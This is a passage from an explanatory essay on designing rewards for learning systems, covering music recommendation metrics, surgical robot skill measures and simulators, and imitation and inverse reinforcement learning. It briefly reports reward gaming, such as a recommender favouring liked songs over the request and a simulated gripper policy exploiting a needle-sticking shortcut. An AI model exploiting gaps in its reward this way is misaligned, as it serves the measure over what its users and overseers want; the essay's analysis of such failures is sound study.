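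This is good evidence that early returns can predict later ones, at least for podcasts. Songs may be different because they have no new episodes to bring people back, and people may play one fifty times in a month and then not want to hear it again for years. Albums and artists are probably more like podcasts. In all these cases, the method estimates how often people will return, and the service still has to decide whether returning is what it wants.

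### What listeners can add

Ratings could help show what listeners enjoy, but people seldom give them, and those who do may not resemble those who don't. One listener's four stars can also mean the same as another's three. Asking listeners which of two songs they prefer avoids this difference in scales, but the answers may still be few and unrepresentative. Neither ratings nor comparisons record why a listener liked a song, so a high rating she gave at a party may be a poor guide to what she wants at bedtime.

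A request in words can supply the circumstances that listening data leaves out. MuChator, Liang and colleagues' system for Douyin Music, answers requests, such as for songs to go with a walk by the sea, with a short list. The developers trained it on facts about music, then on comments and playlists, and then on listening histories. Few examples existed of a listener, a request and a suitable list, so they made their own to teach it to answer requests. They took a song that a listener had saved, attached a request that might have led to it, collected other songs that fitted similar requests, and kept the ten that scored highest for that listener.

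In the last stage of training, the system learned by reinforcement from this reward:

$$R = R_{\text{rel}} \cdot \lambda_{\text{pers}} R_{\text{pers}} + \sum \lambda_{\text{rule}} R_{\text{rule}}$$

$R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a language model judges that the songs fit the request and 0 if it does not. $R_{\text{pers}}$ measures how well the songs suit the listener, and it comes from the app's existing song-ranking model, which had learned from users' behaviour. The two are multiplied, so songs that do not fit the request earn nothing for suiting the listener. The remaining terms come from four fixed rules, which reward a readable answer and songs that exist in the catalogue, and penalise repeated artists and songs that the listener has recently responded well to. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

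ByteDance's developers chose all six parts. They penalised recent favourites to encourage discovery, which will sometimes be wrong for a listener who wanted exactly those songs. When Liang and colleagues removed the part for fitting the request, the personal score rose from 8.4 to 10.5, but the share of songs that fitted the request fell from 89.1% to 43.0%. The system had apparently learned to recommend songs the listener would like whether or not they fitted the request. These figures need some caution because the models that graded the results had also supplied the rewards.

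In a live test of about a month, MuChator raised the number of days on which people played music by 46.49% and their listening time by 77.36%, compared with the app's existing music search. A simpler language model, which had learned only from the example lists, did worse than the existing search on both measures. MuChator had extra training on music as well as the reinforcement stage, so the live test does not show how much of the gain came from the reward. In the offline tests, the reinforcement stage improved the personal score and the fit to the request but reduced the share of the catalogue recommended from 63.1% to 51.1%, even though one of the rules penalised repetition.

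Playlists are another source of data and can serve as demonstrations. A system can learn from someone's running playlist which songs she puts together and in what order. However, people who make playlists may not be typical listeners, and a song may be missing from a list because the listener dislikes it or because she has never heard it. Logs of recommended tracks are even less suitable as demonstrations of taste. A model that learns to predict the next recommended track is copying the old recommender, and it learns about the listener only from how she responded.

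### Calibrating weak signals with a strong one

A service that has a little explicit feedback can use it to work out how well implicit feedback indicates what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for notifications on Twitter. They assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a notification does not value it. They call a signal with a known meaning an anchor. From this anchor and the statistical links between behaviours, they calculated the probability that a user valued a notification, given her other interactions with it.

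A simplified version for music shows the principle. Suppose a player has a button for "never play this again", and listeners never press it for a track they value. They press it for 1% of all tracks. If they value half the tracks they hear, they must press it for 2% of the unwanted ones. Now suppose they press it for 0.4% of the tracks that they finish and 1.8% of the tracks that they skip. Then

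$$P(\text{unwanted} \mid \text{finished}) = \frac{0.4\%}{2\%} = 20\%$$

and the corresponding figure for skipped tracks is 90%. The programmer now has a meaning for each signal without having guessed a weight.

The calculation assumes that people press the button equally often for every unwanted track, whatever else they do. If this is false, the results can be absurd. For example, a group of tracks with a press rate of 3% would come out as 150% unwanted. Milli and colleagues had the same problem. When they assumed that all behaviours were independent of one another among items that users valued equally, nearly every estimate came out below zero. A better model still implied that users were less likely to value a notification if they clicked on it.

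The researchers found that users often opened a notification to see what it was before clicking "See less often", so opening it was associated with rejecting it. Once the model included this link, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification rose from 0.32 to 0.65 if she had clicked on it, and from 0.57 to 0.93 if she had replied to it. The model also learned that a long stay in the app was better evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there than if she was already in the app.

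A music service would have to deal with a similar link. Listeners don't press buttons on a phone that is in their pocket, so tracks that play to the end in the background would collect almost no rejections, and the simple calculation would count nearly all of them as valued. The model would need to include whether the listener was looking at the screen.

The method also relies on rough assumptions about the data. To estimate how often people open notifications that they do or don't value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They describe this step as a heuristic. They then checked whether the estimates had a sensible order, with a reply counting for more than a click, rather than judging the result by engagement, the measure they doubted. This check is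 fairly weak because many wrong sets of estimates would pass it. Milli and colleagues say that such a measure has to be assessed continually, and one further check they suggest is whether it predicts what users say in surveys.

### A separate reward for each listener

An anchor still needs a signal that means the same thing for everyone, but some listeners save every song they like, while others save nothing and just turn up the volume. Interaction-grounded learning tries to work out from behaviour alone which signals mean satisfaction. *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (AIhub, 2023) compares this to getting to know a new dog. The owner cannot ask the dog what it likes, but can offer it things and observe how it reacts.

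The method assumes that rewards are rare, so an action chosen at random will usually fail to please the dog. If the dog barks at nearly everything, barking probably does not mean delight. The method also assumes that communication is consistent, meaning the feedback depends on whether the dog is pleased. The system looks for reactions that are rare when actions are chosen at random and learns which actions produce them. It trains a decoder, which turns a reaction into an estimated reward, together with a policy that maximises this estimate.

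Rare reactions can also signal dislike. If a dog trembles only at the lawnmower, the original method would learn to choose the lawnmower. A later version, IGL-P, therefore has three hidden states instead of two and uses some labelled examples to tell extreme dislike from extreme pleasure. It also learns which reactions are rare separately for each context, so it can handle a cat that wags its tail in anger.

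AIhub describes two tests of IGL-P, neither on music. In image recommendation for Windows users, IGL-P received as much positive feedback as Microsoft's existing system and less negative feedback. Engineers had tuned the existing system's reward function by hand over many years. The other test used data from Facebook news pages, where different groups of readers use emoji reactions differently. IGL-P gave similarly good recommendations to each group, whereas Facebook's earlier reward formulas had served some groups much better than others.

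Both assumptions are doubtful for music. If a player chooses at random from songs that a listener has saved, she may like most of them, so pleasure would be the common reaction and the rare one would mean something else. She may skip songs in the evening because she dislikes them, and on the way to work because she is impatient. The method could include time of day in the context, but it cannot detect every reason her mood changes, and someone has to provide the labelled examples.

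### Engagement and diversity

Even a system that predicts engagement accurately may change listening in ways its reward does not measure. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment on this with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a model chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

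The personal recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.90%, from about 0.08 to 0.10 per user. The increase came from people who would otherwise not have streamed any podcasts. The researchers estimate that people who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer than they would have without the recommendations.

To measure the variety in one person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$, where $s_c$ is the share of her streams in category $c$. It is zero for someone who streams only comedy and 0.69 for someone who divides her streams equally between comedy and news. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the group with personal recommendations. The researchers caution that this comparison is not causal, because the recommendations also changed who streamed at all. A separate estimate, for people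 who would have listened with or without the recommendations, suggests that the recommendations lowered entropy by 0.070.

Each person's podcasts became more alike, while differences between listeners grew by 5.96% on another measure. Streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search, also rose by 10.47%, which suggests that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own and perhaps change their tastes.

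The narrower listening may not have been a loss. Someone who tries podcasts for the first time and finds a subject she likes may well stay with it for two weeks. But Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service and more likely to become paying subscribers. That study was observational, so variety may not have been the reason they stayed. If it was, a system rewarded for streams over two weeks could eventually lose listeners.

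### Engagement as a measure of value

There are still good reasons to use engagement. Everyone who uses a service produces this data, including people who never rate anything. Listeners also choose to spend their time on what they play. If someone returns to an artist on 20 of the next 60 days, when she could have played millions of other tracks or nothing at all, she probably got something out of it. A designer who overrules this evidence has to substitute another idea of good listening, which may just be the designer's own taste. Services can also improve the measure. Spotify replaced the probability that a listener would try a podcast with how often the listener was expected to return to it, and accepted slightly fewer discoveries as a result.

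People also engage with things for reasons other than valuing them. Milli and colleagues cite replying to a post out of anger and watching addictive videos out of temptation. Music probably causes less anger, but people often play it without paying attention, so a system that maximises listening time can succeed by choosing tracks that nobody bothers to turn off. The company also has a commercial interest in engagement. Liang and colleagues present their live test as a way to assess the platform's revenue, then conclude from the same figures that the system has substantially improved the user's experience. Both revenue and experience may have improved, but the figures measure how much people listened and clicked.

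Engagement seems easiest to defend as a measure of enjoyment when comparing two songs for the same listener in similar circumstances, because the same distortions then affect both. It is a poor way to compare an eight-hour sleep playlist with a single song that the listener chose and listened to closely. Listeners are less likely to return to a song over several weeks by accident than to play it by accident, though counting returns also favours familiar songs.

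A service could check its measure by asking a random sample of listeners, just after a track ends, whether they enjoyed it, and comparing their answers with the log. People who were out of the room would not reply, and the missing replies would show how often a track finished with no one listening.

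## Robotic surgery: what can be measured and what cannot

Listeners can tell a music service whether they enjoyed the last track, but nobody can immediately tell a surgical robot whether an operation has worked. The patient is unconscious, and the surgeon may not know for a week. Today, the surgeon usually sits at a console with hand controls, and the robot's arms copy her movements inside the patient through small cuts.

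### What the robot senses

Many researchers use the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot. Each instrument arm has six joints that set the position and angle of the tip, plus a seventh movement that opens and closes the jaws. The camera arm has four joints. A program can calculate each tip's position and speed from the joint positions, though stretch in the drive cables makes the result slightly inexact.

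The robot's joints provide almost no information about the patient. The robot uses an endoscope for this, a thin camera that often has two lenses so that the surgeon can see depth. *LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023) calls the endoscope the only readily available source of information during surgery. Most research systems learn from a prepared list of numbers describing, for example, the shape of a stretched organ, rather than directly from the endoscope's images. Scheikl and colleagues point out that the image processing needed to produce such a list is rarely feasible in a real operation.

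Older da Vinci models do not measure how hard the instrument presses or pulls on tissue. A program can estimate this force from how hard the motors are working, but friction in the cables and at the incision hides much of the signal. Surgeons using these models judge force by watching how far the tissue stretches. Intuitive added force sensing to some instruments for the da Vinci 5, which US regulators cleared in 2024.

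Suppose a surgeon removes a diseased length of bowel and joins the two ends. She has to cut the right vessels and leave both ends enough blood supply to heal. If the join leaks, it usually does so several days after the operation. If the disease was cancer, a pathologist also has to examine the edges of the removed piece for tumour cells. The patient needs weeks to recover. When the last stitch is in, the colour of the bowel is perhaps the best sign available to the robot of whether the join will hold.

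### Time and movement

The simplest measures of surgical skill come from the clock and the joints. Path length is the total distance that the instrument tip travels:

$$L = \sum_t \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the position of the tip at reading $t$. Economy of motion is the shortest distance the tip could have traveled to do the task, divided by the distance it did travel. If the tip travels 30 cm between points that are 20 cm apart in total, its economy is 20/30, or 0.67. Experienced surgeons usually take shorter paths than beginners, so these numbers are useful for marking training exercises. But they don't measure damage to tissue, so an instrument that takes the shortest path has a perfect economy of 1 even if that path goes through an artery.

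Even a time with a clear medical meaning can mislead about a surgeon's skill. To cut a tumour out of a kidney, a surgeon usually clamps the artery first, and the kidney suffers if the clamp stays on too long. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Wang, Wilder and colleagues, 2024) compared these times with other surgeons' ratings of videos of ten surgeons in Michigan. For each extra point in a surgeon's rating on a five-point scale, the share of operations with more than 30 minutes of clamping was 9.4 percentage points higher, but the share that left tumour cells at the cut edge was 8.2 points lower.

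Wang and colleagues suggest that the better surgeons receive the more difficult cases. If so, a reward for short clamping would penalise them for operating on the patients who need them most. A programmer could correct only for the aspects of difficulty that someone has recorded. Wang and colleagues had already adjusted for age, other illnesses, and the size and type of the tumour, among other things.

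### Ratings by other surgeons

Surgeons have developed structured scales for judging an operation by eye. The best known is OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills. Its general part has seven items: respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, use of assistants, flow of the operation, and knowledge of the procedure. GEARS, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills, has six: depth perception, use of both hands together, efficiency, force sensitivity, autonomy, and control of the robot. Raters score each item from 1 to 5.

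A program could compute some of this, such as time and motion. Respect for tissue is harder to compute because its score descriptions use words like "unnecessary" force and "appropriate" handling, which are as hard to program as the baker's "smooth" and "elastic". Some items also make little sense for a machine. Autonomy in GEARS measures how much guidance a trainee needs, so a robot working alone would get full marks for autonomy even if it operated badly.

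Raters need training to agree with one another. In the study planned in *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality*, assessors must reach 70% agreement with reference ratings before they may judge real operations. Wang and colleagues had at least three surgeons rate each clip and found no rater whose scores differed significantly from the average. One surgeon who had submitted videos still complained that the written comments were discordant. Wang and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72. This often-quoted reliability statistic measures how well scores for different steps of the operation correlate, so it could be this high even if the raters disagreed badly.

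### Do better-rated surgeons have healthier patients?

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such ratings are related to patients' outcomes. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each chose and submitted one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared them with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in a statewide register, adjusting complication rates for the risk level of each surgeon's patients.

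| Result | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Second operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 min | 98 min |

These are large differences to predict from a single video. The raters apparently saw something that matters to patients, and nobody has a formula that would extract it from the robot's data. Averaging several ratings probably helped. If ratings of the same video have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, one rating is typically off by more than a third of the gap between the best and worst surgeons, while the average of ten has a standard error of only 0.25 points.

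The Michigan skill ratings predicted early harm, but later results showed that they did not predict the benefits patients wanted from surgery. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, followed 3,631 bypass patients for a year. Patients of the highest-rated surgeons lost 67.2% of their excess weight, against 68.5% for the lowest-rated, which is no real difference. Diabetes went away more often in patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%).

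A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the finding might not hold for other operations. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 25 surgeons and a simpler weight-loss operation, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach. Ratings had no significant correlation with overall complications, although the top quarter of surgeons had fewer second operations (0.24% against 0.92%) and somewhat less bleeding. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, researchers used ratings from bypass videos to predict how surgeons would do at the simpler operation. The top-rated surgeons were faster than the bottom group (76 minutes against 88) but had a similar complication rate (5.7% against 5.5%).

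Birkmeyer and colleagues had raters watch one operation per surgeon, while the complications came from thousands of other operations. The rating reflects something lasting about the surgeon, but a learning robot would need a measure of whether each attempt was better than the last. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a smaller study that comes closer to this. Researchers scored unedited videos of 61 stomach removals, and operations with an OSATS score of 29 or less had 6.49 times the odds of a major early complication. The confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 26.39, so the link could be modest or very strong.

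The ratings are still not a safe training target. The surgeons in the videos were trying to treat their patients, and looking skilful was mostly a by-product. Training a policy for high ratings would reward it for looking skilful, but not for avoiding harm that the camera does not show, such as harm from a neat stitch that is too tight. The correlation between ratings and patient outcomes among human surgeons might not hold for such a policy, and nobody has evidence that it would.

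### Complications as a reward

A programmer could skip the raters and reward the robot when patients recover without complications. This is much closer to what everybody wants, but learning from it is very slow. If two policies' true complication rates differed as much as those of Birkmeyer's best and worst surgeons, telling them apart would take roughly 160 patients per policy by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Detecting the corresponding difference in death rates would take about 5,500 patients per policy.

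That is for a single comparison between two finished policies, and a learner makes many comparisons. As with the apple harvest, researchers would also have to score thousands of movements from one late result, and some patients heal badly even after a faultless operation. Meanwhile, the robot would be practising on people. For these reasons, researchers train their policies in simulators.

### A reward for one stitch

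A simulator can always supply a reward because it contains the exact position of every object, so the programmer only has to choose which positions count as success. *SurgicAI* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this for suturing. It divides a stitch into grasping the needle, placing it at the entry hole, inserting it, handing it to the other arm, and pulling it out. The surface being stitched is a simulated practice model with the holes already marked.

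For insertion, an attempt succeeds if all of these are true:

- the needle has passed through both the entry hole and the exit hole
- it is within 5 mm of its target position
- its direction is within 10 degrees of the right one

The simple reward is 0 for success and −1 otherwise. There is also a reward that gives partial credit:

$$r = -\left(\frac{d_{\text{trans}}}{100} + \frac{d_{\text{angle}}}{10}\right)$$

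The two $d$ terms are the errors in position and angle. If they are in millimetres and degrees, as in the success test, then an error of one degree is penalised as much as an error of ten millimetres. Wu and colleagues say their success thresholds can be adjusted. They also criticise hand-made rewards in general, which they say can introduce bias and leave a policy stuck on a poor solution.

A surgeon would also want to know whether the needle tore the tissue and whether the stitch took in enough tissue to hold, but the reward has no term for either. It also omits the tension of the thread once tied, which affects both leaks and blood supply. The position of the holes is taken as given, although choosing where a stitch should go in damaged tissue is a large part of the skill.

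The programmer could add some of this. Scheikl and colleagues' LapGym has 12 practice environments, some with soft tissue that the robot can grasp or cut, and its physics engine calculates forces. A penalty for force would then take one line of code, but it would need a weight per newton, which no surgeon has stated. Measuring healing would require a model of the patient over the following week, and these simulators stop when the movement is finished.

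### What robots have learned from written rewards

For many smaller jobs, a geometric reward works. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SurRoL*, built ten simulated tasks for the da Vinci Research Kit. In nine of them the robot receives a negative reward until it meets the goal, such as bringing the instrument tip within 5 mm of a point just above a needle. The tenth is to keep a moving cube in view, with this reward:

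$$r = 1 - \left(\lVert p - p_c \rVert + 0.1\,|\theta|\right)$$

Here $p$ is the cube's position in the image, $p_c$ is the centre of the image, and $\theta$ is how far the camera has rolled from the desired angle. If the cube is 0.2 from the centre and the camera is off by 0.5 radians, the reward is 0.75. The reward measures almost exactly what a person would mean by keeping the cube in view, and the system learned to follow it.

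For the other tasks, Xu and colleagues used hindsight experience replay. When the instrument misses its target, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with the place the instrument reached as the goal, so a failed attempt also provides a successful example. This only works when a program can check any result against any goal, which is easy for positions. The method was enough for the camera tasks with a fixed goal. Picking up small objects also required demonstrations, which the researchers generated with a hand-written program. Passing a block from one arm to the other failed even with demonstrations.

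The policies also worked on the real robot. One picked up a piece of gauze and put it within 5 mm of its target in 24 of 25 attempts. Another centred a stationary cube in nine attempts out of ten, although the real test allowed three times the position error and ten times the angle error of the simulated one.

These tasks also show why the success test must be chosen carefully. Xu and colleagues trained two policies to pick up a needle. In one simulation, the needle stuck to the gripper once it came within 2 mm, a shortcut that earlier simulators had used. In the other, the gripper had to hold the needle by friction. The best policies succeeded 82.0% and 83.5% of the time in their own simulations. In 50 attempts each on the real robot, the first succeeded 29 times and the second 43. The first policy often closed the gripper near the needle without touching it, which had been enough to pick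 it up in simulation.

*SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot to take a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. It compared eight versions of the robot's policy, all trained on simulated demonstrations. They grasped the retractor in 80% to 96% of simulated attempts, but in 22% to 90% of attempts on the real robot. Removing the processing step that marked out the instrument in the image lowered success by six points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. A developer with only the simulated scores would have had little reason to keep that step.

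Training also takes many attempts. Xu and colleagues' system learned many of the harder tasks within about 2,000, which a simulator can easily run. If ten surgeons rated each attempt, as in Birkmeyer's study, that would require about 20,000 ratings.

### Tests in a living animal

The group behind SurRoL has since tested its methods in a live animal. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced the work and its publication in *Science Robotics*. The university calls it the world's first test of several automated surgical tasks in a live animal. The robot lifted tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and put clips on blood vessels.

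The system's only sensor is the endoscope. Vision models trained on large collections of images identify what is in view and estimate how far away it is. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the SurRoL simulator then chooses the movements, and a controller keeps correcting the instrument's position using the camera image. The policy was used on the real robot without further training. Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal tests, said performance stayed stable when the lighting and the appearance of the tissue changed.

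This is stronger evidence than a test with a cube on a table, because living tissue moves and bleeds. It also partly addresses Scheikl and colleagues' concern that positions are too hard to extract from endoscope images. But the tests involved separate tasks within an operation, and the announcement covers their completion but not how the animal healed. The university describes the robot as a possible third hand for the surgeon.

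### Where the line falls

When robots have learned surgical tasks from written rewards, somebody had already decided where the needle, clip or camera should go, and the test ended before the tissue could respond. A program can check that a clip lies fully across the vessel the surgeon pointed to, but it has no comparable way to check that this was the right vessel to close or that the tissue beyond it will survive. Whether a program can measure success has little to do with how difficult the movement is. Xu and colleagues' system failed to pass a block between two arms, although that goal is trivial to write. Deciding to stop cutting requires no movement, but it is hard to write a rule for whether the decision was right.

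Some goals are nearly measurable, and better equipment could make them so. With force sensors, a programmer can at least limit how hard the robot pulls, though the safe limit differs between a bowel and a tendon. Surgeons can also inject a dye that glows under near-infrared light where blood is flowing, so a camera can detect some of what they used to guess about blood supply. A program could measure the brightness, but someone would still have to decide what level indicates enough blood flow for a given patient.

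Joining up enough of the easy pieces does not necessarily produce a whole operation. Wu and colleagues join their five steps into a stitch, using a second policy to choose which step comes next. This describes the job reasonably well on a model with marked holes, but in a patient a stitch could pass all five tests and still be in the wrong place. If the surgeon marked the places herself, the robot would need only the geometric reward, and she would still decide where the stitches go.

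## Learning from demonstrations: copying actions and inferring goals

A surgeon who cannot write a rule for where each stitch should go can still place the stitches while a machine records the camera image and her hand movements. In *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025) describe this as a main advantage of learning from demonstrations, because experts' skills contain tacit knowledge that they cannot put into words.

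A system can learn from a recorded demonstration in two ways. It can copy the actions, which researchers call behavioural cloning, or infer a reward function that would explain them, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

### Copying the actions

Take the household robot whose owner wanted both speed and unscuffed walls. She drives it around her flat by remote control, and several times a second it stores its camera image together with her steering command. Each stored pair is a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ she took in it. With $N$ pairs, the programmer trains a policy $\pi_\theta$, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, to make this loss as small as possible:

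$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Training goes as follows:

1. The program feeds a batch of stored images to the policy, which outputs a probability for every possible command.
2. It compares these probabilities with the owner's actual commands. If the policy gave her command a probability of 0.8, that pair adds 0.22 to the sum. If it gave only 0.1, the pair adds 2.30.
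3. It changes $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch.
4. It stops when the loss on recordings held back from training no longer falls.

This procedure uses no reward, and the robot does not have to practise. Programmers train image classifiers the same way, so they can use the same software. But a robot's steering determines what its camera shows next, whereas mislabelling a photograph does not change which one a classifier gets next.

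### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the robot turns slightly too far left in the hallway. It is now closer to the wall than its owner ever drove it, and no image in its training data looks like the current camera image. Its next command is less reliable, so it may move even closer to the wall. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors can compound, so that the gap between the robot's performance and its owner's can grow with the square of the length of the task.

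The result has a short statement. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of an attempt of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy. Let $e$ be the rate at which the copy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator met. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + e\,T^2$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the extra cost can be as high as 40. If errors did not compound, it would be $eT$, or 0.2. The figure of 40 is the worst case, in which every error happens on the first step and spoils all 200 steps. An attempt contains 0.2 errors on average, which gives 0.2 × 200 = 40. If errors are equally likely at every step, each spoils about 100 steps on average, and the extra cost is about 20.

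Some tasks come close to this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. When used, it has only its own previous prediction as input. For the same $e$ and $T$, their formula gives an average of 17.7 wrong items.

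The cost of a mistake depends on whether it can be undone. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is still $e$ in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most $ueT$. In the hallway, an expert could steer back within a step or two, so $u$ might be 2 and the limit 0.4. If the robot can fall down the stairs on its first move, $u$ is close to 200 and the limit is back at about 40. In surgery, $u$ is small for a badly placed stitch, which the surgeon can take out and redo, but much larger for a cut artery.

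### Expert labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ordinary cloning keeps the error rate low only in the situations the demonstrator met. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower it in other situations. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy on the recording. The policy then attempts the task. The expert labels every situation the policy reaches with the action she would have taken, and the program adds these pairs to the data and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the view from beside the wall, labelled with the command to steer away.

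The method beat earlier ones in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human supplied the labels, and in Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program could supply as many labels as the researchers wanted.

This takes a lot of a human expert's time. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, even if each round includes unlimited attempts. Two hundred rounds with one 200-step attempt in each would require 40,000 labels. Labelling is also awkward because the expert has to choose the right steering command for an image without feeling the robot respond. Collecting the data also means letting a half-trained policy make mistakes. Ross and colleagues let the expert take the controls for part of the time in early rounds, mainly to keep the first policies out of situations that a better one would never reach. That may be acceptable in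 a flat, but nobody would collect such data from a patient.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes and recovers from them is an easier source of the same information, so a slightly clumsy demonstration can be better training material than a flawless one. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that recordings of people playing the building game Minecraft naturally contain many mistakes and recoveries. The recordings for their robotics and control tasks came from expert programs that rarely went wrong, so the researchers had to add recoveries collected with DAgger.

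### Inferring a reward by matching features

Copying a demonstrated left turn is no use in a flat where the door is on the right. A reward function inferred from the demonstration could still apply there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) add in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a reward function is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy.

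In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a method that does not even need to find the right reward function. The programmer lists features of a trajectory $\tau$ that might matter to the demonstrator, $f(\tau)$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau)$. The expected reward of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid \pi] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[f(\tau) \mid \pi]$$

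so a policy whose average features $\mu(\pi)$ equal the demonstrator's earns exactly what she earns, whatever the weights are. If the match is only approximate, the loss is at most the length of $w$ times the distance between the two averages. In the original version, the features are discounted sums over the steps of the trajectory.

For the household robot, the features could be minutes and scuffs. Suppose the flat offers three routes and the owner demonstrates ten drives:

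| Route | Minutes | Scuffs | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Middle | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Careful | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Her drives average 12.2 minutes and 1.8 scuffs. If she minds one scuff as much as $k$ extra minutes, her average score is $-12.2 - 1.8k$, and any policy with the same two averages has the same average score as hers, whatever $k$ is.

To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. When no weights let the demonstrator beat every policy on the list by a clear margin, one of those policies, or a mixture of several, matches her.

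The guarantee covers only the listed features. If the owner also avoided the nursery while the baby slept, and that wasn't listed, a robot could match her minutes and scuffs perfectly and still wake the baby every day. Feature matching also reproduces her average number of scuffs, including any she made by accident.

### The maximum-entropy model

In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues gave a formula for a demonstrator who usually chooses well but not always:

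$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The demonstrator is more likely to choose a trajectory with a higher reward, and equally likely to choose either of two trajectories with equal rewards. This form assumes that actions have predictable results. Among all the probability distributions whose average features match the demonstrations, this one has the greatest entropy, which means it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

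The program looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. It starts from a guess and repeatedly changes $w$ in the direction

$$\bar f_{\text{demo}} - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau)$$

which is the demonstrated average minus the average that the current weights predict. If the model predicts more scuffs than the owner made, the penalty for scuffs goes up. The changes stop when the two averages agree, so this method matches features as well, but it also produces a specific reward function.

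For the ten drives, the best weights are about −0.276 per minute and −0.415 per scuff. They give the fast, middle and careful routes probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, as in the table. Dividing the scuff weight by the minute weight gives 1.5 minutes per scuff, the trade-off that the owner could not quantify and the programmer would otherwise have had to guess.

### Several rewards for the same demonstration

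The answer is less definite if she drives only once, along the middle route, and the programmer assumes that she chose the best route available. The middle route beats the fast one if $k$ is greater than about 0.67, and it beats the careful one if $k$ is less than 8. Every rate in between explains the demonstration, and so do some stranger reward functions:

| Reward | Fast | Middle | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
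| Minus minutes, minus 2 per scuff | −18 | −14 | −20 |
| Minus minutes, minus 6 per scuff | −34 | −18 | −20 |
| Twice the first reward, plus 100 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every route is optimal under the constant reward, including the middle one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this ambiguity in 2000. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes feature matching and entropy as criteria that later researchers added to deal with it.

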